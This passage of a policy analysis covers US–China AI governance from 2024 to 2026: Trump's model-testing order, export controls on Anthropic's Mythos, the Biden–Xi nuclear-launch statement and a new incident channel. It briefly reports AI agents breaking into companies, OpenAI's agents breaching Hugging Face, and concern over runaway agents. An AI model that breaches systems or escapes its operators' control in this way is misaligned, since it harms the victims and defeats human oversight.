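| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Reportedly called Trump before he cancelled, but Musk and Zuckerberg's company say they spoke to him only afterwards | Reportedly against |
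| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Appealed to Trump days before the planned signing | Wanted compulsory testing |
| IDAIS scientists | None reported | Not known |

The officials running AI policy that June were mostly political and economic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and an economic adviser as the people in charge, while CAISI's Chris Fall held technical meetings. The order requires the NSA to consult the president's science adviser about the threshold for covered models. Researchers may receive the test results but have no other part in the testing process.

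Neither WIRED's account of the order nor Frazier and Rozenshtein's mentions a scientists' statement, a Chinese scientist or a shared red line. No public document shows anyone in the administration citing any of these as a reason for the order.

The clearest case of an American politician doing so is Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats. On 29 April he hosted the Capitol discussion with Max Tegmark, which Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined from China. Xue said the two countries should look for "safe zones" where they could work on AI safety despite their rivalry, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. On 11 May, before Trump travelled to Beijing, Sanders cited the scientists' warning and asked the two presidents to let top scientists develop "AI redlines". His request, in his office's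 *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, concerned the summit rather than the testing order and counts as a change in wording by one senator.

Other politicians attacked Sanders for holding the discussion. Senator Dave McCormick called it "crazy" in an interview with Fox. The Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation except the United States set the global standard. He was one of the order's main supporters, so he evidently took the danger seriously but did not want Chinese scientists to help define the response.

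After that reaction, an American official persuaded by Chinese scientists would have had good reason not to say so. The lack of citations in Washington is therefore weaker evidence against the dialogues' influence than it would be in Beijing, where officials can quote Xue Lan without embarrassment. Still, Mythos, the banks and the companies explain the order well enough without the dialogues.

Scientists may have had more influence indirectly. AI safety researchers had argued for years that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the practice. When officials suddenly needed a policy, company leaders could describe one that already worked. But this influence came through American companies and their staff, and began before the first IDAIS meeting.

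### Export controls and an unpublished framework

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. Lutnick told the company that it needed permission before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took the models down. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use them, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

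He lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, S&P Global (2026) reported.

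This episode went further than anything in the June order. On the scale used here, it was a binding rule that changed conduct within days. It was also aimed partly at China, and it shows that an American official may see a restriction on a dangerous model as a safety measure while the Chinese government may see it as another export control.

The voluntary testing framework was ready by early August. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that AI agents had broken into real companies by then, which gave officials another reason to finish it. The White House showed the framework to companies but did not publish it. According to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, a company would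 have to store the model securely, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

The framework excludes open models, which nobody can recall after release and which are the kind the Fudan team tested for replication. It also leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the tests work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and proposes that independent federal research centres check the assessments. A secret threshold would also be a problem for any agreement with China, because Beijing could not match or verify it.

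### Congress and the midterms

The Republican-led Congress passed no law restricting frontier AI. A bipartisan draft in June would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). In October senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI systems did things their designers had not intended.

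Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes their plans. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and wants companies to be liable when their systems cause harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, has called for an independent agency with power over AI developers. Independent testing is the proposal closest to what the IDAIS scientists have requested since 2023.

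Trump can veto any AI bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year, or wait for an accident to change Republican minds. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will produce lighter rules.

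Even if a testing law passes, it will be hard to attribute it to the dialogues. Most voters polled in October said the government was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, but many are also angry about data centres and electricity bills. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named energy costs among his priorities. Democrats have promised hearings at which they would call AI executives to testify under oath. They could also call scientists, and lawmakers' questions would then be a better test of the scientists' influence than anything so far.

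States have moved faster. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the Venice statement had proposed a year earlier. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the Venice statement, co-led the expert group whose report informed the law. But he advised on California's rules at the governor's request, and state legislators were already debating frontier AI before the Venice meeting. This is probably the strongest American case of a dialogue participant helping to shape a binding rule, though he did so through a domestic committee, as Xue Lan did in China.

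### Whether rules lose the race

Trump cancelled the May signing on the usual American argument against regulating AI, that any delay helps China. The day after the June order, Sheehan replied that China had caught up while its companies faced the heaviest AI rules in the world. Beijing has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations since 2021. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register models and ask them thousands of test questions before release, and at least 90 percent of the answers to politically sensitive questions must be "correct". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. Yet by early 2025 DeepSeek's models could compete with American ones.

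Sheehan does not claim that regulation helped China catch up. He gives more weight to researchers, money and computing power. He thinks Beijing limited the damage by issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them. Regulators also learned from years of meetings with companies.

His example refutes the strongest form of the argument, that a country with demanding AI rules must fall behind. But the rules did cause the delays he describes, and Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without them. China was also behind and could copy methods that the leader had already proved, so it may have lost less from a delay than the leader would. Delays from testing for political content are also a poor guide to how much limits on what a model can do would slow a company down.

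The length of the delay matters more than whether there is one. If an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, a 90-day wait could use up half of that lead, and a 30-day wait about a sixth. The company would lose less of its lead if it kept working on its next model during the review, although the framework's limits on employee access could slow that work. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that companies taking part would release models later than those that don't, but still think the security is worth the delay.

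American companies have regained some of their advantage since DeepSeek's success, and Sheehan attributes this recovery to their greater capital and computing power. If those resources matter as much as he thinks, a voluntary 30-day test is unlikely to decide the race. The test is also a much lighter burden than the one Chinese companies already carry.

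## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a single sentence that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest red line on AI that the American and Chinese governments share. Chinese officials had resisted similar American proposals for a year. The IDAIS scientists deserve little credit for the statement, because none of their red lines concerns nuclear launches. But a group of American and Chinese security experts had discussed the subject in private for years, and some of them have suggested that the presidents adopted the group's idea.

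### Two readouts and a correction

In the White House readout, both presidents endorse "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence comes in a paragraph about AI, although it doesn't mention AI. The leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems just before it, and stress developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" just after it.

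China published two accounts on the same day. The main readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words as the American text but omits the risks of AI systems and the sentence on military AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both and nearly matches the American text as a whole. The two governments had evidently agreed on the whole passage, though Beijing gave the nuclear part more prominence.

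Xinhua, China's state news agency, worded the sentence slightly differently in two reports, but neither version changes the meaning much. Han and Yang, who reported from Lima for its Chinese service, wrote that human control "should" continue. The English report *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added that humans should have this control "instead of AI".

RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, describes the Biden–Xi statement as a political declaration that does not legally bind either country. The presidents did not sign a treaty or other formal agreement.

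### What the sentence leaves out

Deciding to launch is one step in a long process. Satellites and radars watch for missiles, people or software assess whether an alarm is real, planners match weapons to targets, and advisers present options. A leader then chooses, and a communications network carries the order to the forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

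The Lima sentence covers only a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit AI in early warning, targeting, advice to commanders or conventional weapons, even conventional weapons that could destroy the other side's nuclear forces. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists several kinds of AI that militaries could use in these roles: models that classify data, models that predict events and generative AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua, Qi Haotian writes that armed forces are embedding AI at many points in systems that combine people and machines, so the difficulty goes beyond who controls "the button".

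Suppose a country's early-warning software reports 40 missiles heading for its silos. A second program calculates that they will land in 12 minutes, compares several responses and recommends an immediate counterattack. An officer authorized to order a launch sees a one-page summary and a countdown. With two minutes to decide and no way to inspect the raw data, he approves the recommendation.

This complies with the Lima statement because a human being made the decision and could have refused. It complies even though software detected the attack, chose the response and set the deadline, and it would still comply if the 40 missiles did not exist. In the United States and China, the national leader, not an officer, has the authority to launch, but a president just woken by aides would have much the same problem.

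The officer's approval is a weak safeguard if he trusts the software too much. Software that raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and never misses a real attack would produce about 100 false alarms in a million days. If one real attack came in that time, any given alarm would be about 99 percent likely to be false. Yet the officer would have learned in training, correctly, that the software is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the satellite warning.

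The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, it committed to keeping a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The country in the example would probably break that promise, because nobody checked the warning or the advice before the officer saw it.

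### A year and a half of American requests

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, the Deccan Herald reported. That February, American diplomats had put the pledge into a draft declaration on military AI that they wanted other countries to endorse, but by November they had taken it out because they feared it would become a "stumbling block".

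Biden raised the subject with Xi that same month in Woodside, California. One newspaper had predicted a joint pledge, but the two sides agreed only that Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, would keep talking. Lawfare suggests two reasons for China's caution. The United States had already made the promise unilaterally, so it was offering China nothing new in return. China may also have thought less of the proposal because a rival made it, a tendency called "reactive devaluation".

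In the first half of 2024, China declined a follow-up meeting on nuclear arms control (Hammer, 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). On 2 May, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match a pledge made by the United States, Britain and France (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*). Chinese officials rejected the proposal later that month, at the first official US–China talks on AI. The White House disclosed the rejection in June, according to *China won't rule out AI-controlled nuclear weapons*, an opinion article in The Hill that quotes Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council official responsible for technology.

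In September 2024 China also did not join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul. The declaration called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). Two months later, Xi agreed to the statement with Biden in Lima.

Sullivan gives the fullest account of the negotiation. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that it took more than a year, though he told PBS nearly a year. He says Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would visibly separate China's position from Russia's. Sullivan is describing his own success, but the public record of requests and refusals supports his account.

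### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua began their track 2 dialogue in October 2019, with money from Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025, when several members described the work in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They had met 14 times by June 2026.

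In the early rounds, each team circulated memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, considered these memos among its most useful products. Each side has a reason to cut corners if it believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, and the memos showed that both sides did.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-game specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote fictional crises for the teams to discuss. Her first set included one on AI and nuclear weapons. She left unclear which country had caused the accident so that neither team had to defend its own government. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone repeatedly stressed keeping humans in the loop.

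Two people at the January 2025 event linked the dialogue's work to the Lima statement. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said its participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the two presidents had "endorsed this principle". Forrest went further and traced the agreement to the dialogue's glossary of AI terms. Neither named an official or document that carried the idea from the dialogue to either president. Kahl's statement could also be true if the presidents had never heard of the dialogue.

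The idea probably did not originate in these talks. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), the first public account of them, lists four subjects: targets that AI weapons should not attack, proportionality and human oversight, data that nobody should use for training, and international norms. It does not mention nuclear launch decisions. The two teams did agree that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", but that principle is much more general, and militaries already discussed it.

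The dialogue may even have got the idea from the American government. Kahl was head of policy at the Pentagon when the Pentagon published the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and he joined the dialogue after leaving office. American participants who argued for human control of launches were recommending what their government already wanted.

The dialogue could more plausibly have influenced Beijing. Fu and her colleagues could have told Chinese officials that the American proposal was sincere and explained what its terms meant. Dong Ting, who worked on the glossary, said the two teams used phrases such as "meaningful human control" to find out why they understood AI differently. Such knowledge would help a diplomat judge an unfamiliar sentence, but there is no public evidence that anybody used it this way. The dialogue was also almost five years old when China rejected the proposal in May 2024,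 so it does not explain why China accepted one in November.

Sullivan's article calls track 2 talks valuable but "no substitute" for talks between governments, and it does not credit any dialogue with the Lima sentence. On this evidence, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have made agreement somewhat easier but was probably not decisive.

### Why China changed its answer

On the evening of the Lima meeting, reporters asked Sullivan what had changed Beijing's position since Seoul, and he told them to ask the Chinese (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Chinese officials have not publicly explained the change either.

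The wording may largely explain why China accepted the Lima statement after its earlier refusals. The American, British and French pledge covers actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision, and the Seoul text has a similarly wide scope. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so China could accept it and still use AI in early warning, targeting or communications. If China's negotiators insisted on the narrower version, their earlier refusals make more sense, though nobody who took part has confirmed this.

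The timing probably mattered too. This was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and Donald Trump had just won the election. Xi said repeatedly in Lima that he wanted stable relations through the transition. Agreeing to a sentence on nuclear weapons let him end his dealings with Biden well and look responsible as he began dealing with Trump, while conceding little.

Beijing may also have wanted to distance itself from Russia's nuclear threats. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, links the subject's importance to Russian "sabre-rattling". But Russia had been making these threats since 2022, so they explain the timing no better than the expert dialogue does.

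### Policy before and after Lima

American policy changed very little. The pledge dated from 2022. In October 2024, a month before the meeting, a national security memorandum from Biden had made it an explicit prohibition, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The annual defence act, which Biden signed that December, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Congress had been working on the act for months before Lima, so the statement is unlikely to have led to that provision.

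NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. But the principle already fitted Chinese practice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch.

China's declared doctrine has also stayed the same. In a November 2025 white paper, the government repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first and would keep its arsenal at "the minimum level required for national security", according to Liang (2026). American intelligence agencies meanwhile said China had put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

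Chinese military writing gives some reason to worry about the parts of the launch process that the Lima sentence leaves out. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a leading textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, allows for launching after China has confirmed that enemy missiles are on their way but before they land. A country that plans to do this depends heavily on its early-warning system and has only minutes to check a warning. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, writes that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Officers who think this way would be reluctant to explain their warning software to Americans.

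There is no public evidence that either country changed a launch procedure or removed any software because of the Lima statement. Such evidence would be hard to find because, according to RSIS, both governments are opaque about AI's role in nuclear command. On the scale used here, the statement changed only official wording.

#### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on the subject for the first time. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS.

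The United States voted no. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to five. According to the United Nations record, only Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia joined the United States in voting against it, and China neither opposed it nor was one of the five countries that abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the objection to the broader text was that it might lead to "a global governance regime" for AI.

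These votes are weak evidence that either government has gone back on the Lima statement. The nuclear resolution covers far more than the decision to launch, and it begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which no nuclear power was likely to welcome. But the two governments could have proposed a narrower resolution of their own if they had wanted to turn their statement into a worldwide rule.

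| Text | Who accepted it | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The United States; Britain and France made a similar pledge | Critical actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision |
| Seoul declaration, September 2024 | Many countries, but not China | All actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
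| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 countries, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

### The value of a first joint sentence

The argument that the Lima statement merely restated existing practice is strong. AI Frontiers points out that an American leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would soon lose the power to do it, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. On the day of the statement, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. In terms of the earlier calculation, the gain *G* from crossing this red line was close to zero for both countries, so they would have kept to it without an agreement.

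However, *G* could grow. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to automate its retaliation, and faster missiles or better AI could make automation more attractive. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, although most accounts say that human officers remained part of it. Allen argued in 2020 that governments accept limits more easily before they have built a technology into their military plans. On this view, the best time to forbid automated launches is while no government wants them.

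Sullivan argues instead that the Lima statement showed the two countries could manage a risk together while competing. He told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and hoped that later talks would build on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired American general, cites the statement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, describes the sentence as a clear red line and suggests extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and to other weapons that deter a major attack. Britain and France have already promised more than the Lima statement requires, so Russia's agreement would add the most.

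McGuire also considers the Lima statement sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model. He thinks nuclear launch is "likely a class of one" because there is no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He seems right about outright bans. The evidence so far also favours him over Sullivan, because in two years the governments have published no joint text extending the nuclear promise. The statement was still worth making, because if either country automates part of its launch decision, the other can point to a promise that both presidents made in public.

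### Bessent's claim about all military decisions

On 20 November 2026, two years after Lima, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a much broader agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. He described this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

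Bessent gave three versions of the promise in one interview. In the first, humans would always be involved in "any military decisions" made by SI, or super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. In the second, AI would not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the third, nobody would launch a "major military operation" unless a human was involved.

The first version is much stricter than the other two. Taken literally, it would cover the guns on American and Chinese warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because the crew would be too slow. The other versions would allow these, and perhaps a drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle, depending on what counts as "major". All three require less of the human than Lima does, because someone who switches on a weapon in the morning is involved in what it does that afternoon but doesn't necessarily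 control it.

Neither government included the promise in any written statement it released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week later, neither side had explained how the promise would work. After Biden and Xi met in Lima, by contrast, both governments published nearly the same sentence within a day.

Bessent's claim is still plausible. China's ambassador to the UN had asked in September for humans to keep the final decision over military AI, and Xi often says that AI must remain under human control. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Each president could have agreed to a loose version of this principle without changing what his armed forces do. But until the governments publish a text, the claim is best treated as one official's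 description of a conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could issue a text.

### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, as Sullivan points out, but they cannot count algorithms or easily tell what each one can do. A single setting may determine whether a program waits for human approval, and an engineer could change it after the inspectors left. A government could also show inspectors one version and use another. Neither the United States nor China is likely to reveal its real warning software, because the other could learn how to blind or deceive it. Sun thinks mutual transparency on nuclear weapons will be hard to achieve in the near term, and McGuire believes that any AI safety agreement with China would be impossible to verify.

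Governments could detect some violations by reading each other's published rules, watching military exercises, intercepting communications and recruiting informants. But the chance of catching a violation, *p* in the earlier calculation, would be small. A country would then keep its promise only if the harm *H* it would do itself by breaking the promise exceeded the gain *G*.

The Lima promise passes that test for now. An automated launch could start a nuclear war by accident, and leaders have strong reasons to keep such a decision for themselves. Bessent's broader promise does much worse. A drone that waits for permission may lose to one that does not, especially if the enemy has jammed its radio link, so *G* could be large in wartime. Verification would therefore matter more for conventional weapons than for nuclear launches. It would also be harder, because there would be thousands of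 weapons to check instead of two command systems.

Some useful measures do not depend on inspection. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and proposes that the two countries divide the command process into stages and identify the risks of each. They could then compare rules, such as how many independent sensors must confirm an attack or whether a person must look at the raw data. Each country would benefit from following such rules whether or not the other did, as with the locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

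Qi proposes a communication channel that officials would use only to establish whether an apparent AI malfunction was real, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. They would exchange a few agreed facts, such as the time of the event, the systems affected and any signs of deception. This would probably take longer than the two minutes the officer had in the example, so it would help him only if his country's rules also gave him more time to decide.

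## Talks between the two governments, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold more until September 2026. Days after the talks resumed, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel through which each would tell the other about a dangerous AI event. Scientists had recommended international reporting of AI incidents since at least the Venice statement of 2024. But the Trump administration proposed the channel, and the scientists had very little access to that administration. Fear of AI hacking probably did more than any expert paper to restart the talks.

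### Geneva and the gap that followed

The delegations met on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had met in California. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Any American question about how Chinese companies test their models might well have gone to a diplomat.

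The agenda was mainly military, and China turned down the American proposal on nuclear launches. In their readouts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" rather than producing results. The two governments later agreed to a second round, but had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025.

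Trump did not hold official AI talks with China in 2025 either, when he was escalating a trade war with the country. Private experts kept meeting in track 2 dialogues, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group met three more times between January 2025 and June 2026. Expert meetings were therefore not enough to bring officials together in 2025. Something else must have changed by 2026, although the experts may have made it easier for official talks to resume. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the long silence "remarkable" given the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue.

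### The agreement in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. He and Xi agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. Bessent disclosed the agreement and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then confirmed it, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Before the summit, analysts had said both leaders were worried about autonomous weapons, hacking and AI-designed bioweapons.

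Much of the attention went to chips instead. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, was not on the White House's first list of 16 business leaders for the trip, but he boarded Trump's plane when it refuelled in Alaska. This led to speculation, which Fudan University recounts, though sources at Nvidia said the company had known of the plan for two days.

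The presidents had agreed to hold talks, but in late July the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026), which reported that Bessent was due to lead the American team. Officials wanted to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). By early September, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, expected the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office.

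### Bessent and He Lifeng in New York

The two sides discussed AI during trade talks. Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy, in Manhattan on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg reports that four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The ministry apparently either did not count the 2024 Geneva talks or meant the first dialogue under Trump.

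Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Chip controls were not up for negotiation, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Bessent then told CNBC that he hoped to negotiate protocols on runaway AI agents and on non-state groups, including hackers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He added that AI laboratories were responsible for what their agents did and could slow down whenever they wanted. He expected officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Runaway agents and non-state groups are dangers for which *G* is small in the earlier calculation. His list did not include the two states' hacking of each other.

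### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Late the next night, the White House announced both a dialogue and an incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September.

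| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

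ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages in full. Apart from the name, they match so closely that the negotiators must have agreed on the wording, as they had in Lima. Researchers use "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in terms is mostly harmless, but an official deciding whether to send an alert will need to know if an "SI incident" can involve an ordinary chatbot.

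Trump's post and his fact sheet conflict less than they seem to, because neither limits what either country may build. Trump said that week that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel does not affect that leadership, since telling a rival about an accident does not slow American companies down.

For the same reason, the agreement was modest. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). AI came seventh in China's list of eight results. On the scale used here, the governments had agreed to create an institution and a channel, but neither text required a company or an agency to do anything.

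China's text also mentioned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which both sides agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". It is unclear which of the two lines officials would use if software in a drone or warship malfunctioned.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that competition would still continue. Two days later an editorial in the state newspaper China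 Daily supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief report from the financial news site BigGo Finance. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips shortly before the summit, and the dispute over them remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts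 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent made his claim about human involvement in military decisions a day later, in the interview that AsiaOne reported.

The leaders therefore talked about AI in November, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the planned dialogue session or, if they did, who attended. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works. Two days before the summit, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

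In the September texts, the governments promised only an "exchange", so they could count the presidents' conversation as the November meeting. That would be a poor substitute, because two presidents who also have tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments to discuss will not work out what an alert should contain.

### What restarted the talks

Fear of hacking best fits the timing. Mythos appeared in April, and the presidents agreed to a dialogue in May. The same official, Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive about the model, helped to revive Trump's testing order, and then led the talks with China. Geopolitechs asked in the title of an earlier article whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue. China also had reason to worry, because its banks and power companies run on software with undiscovered flaws, and Anthropic had not given them early access to Mythos, which could find those flaws.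 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, too late to explain the May agreement, but the breach may explain why incidents were so prominent by September.

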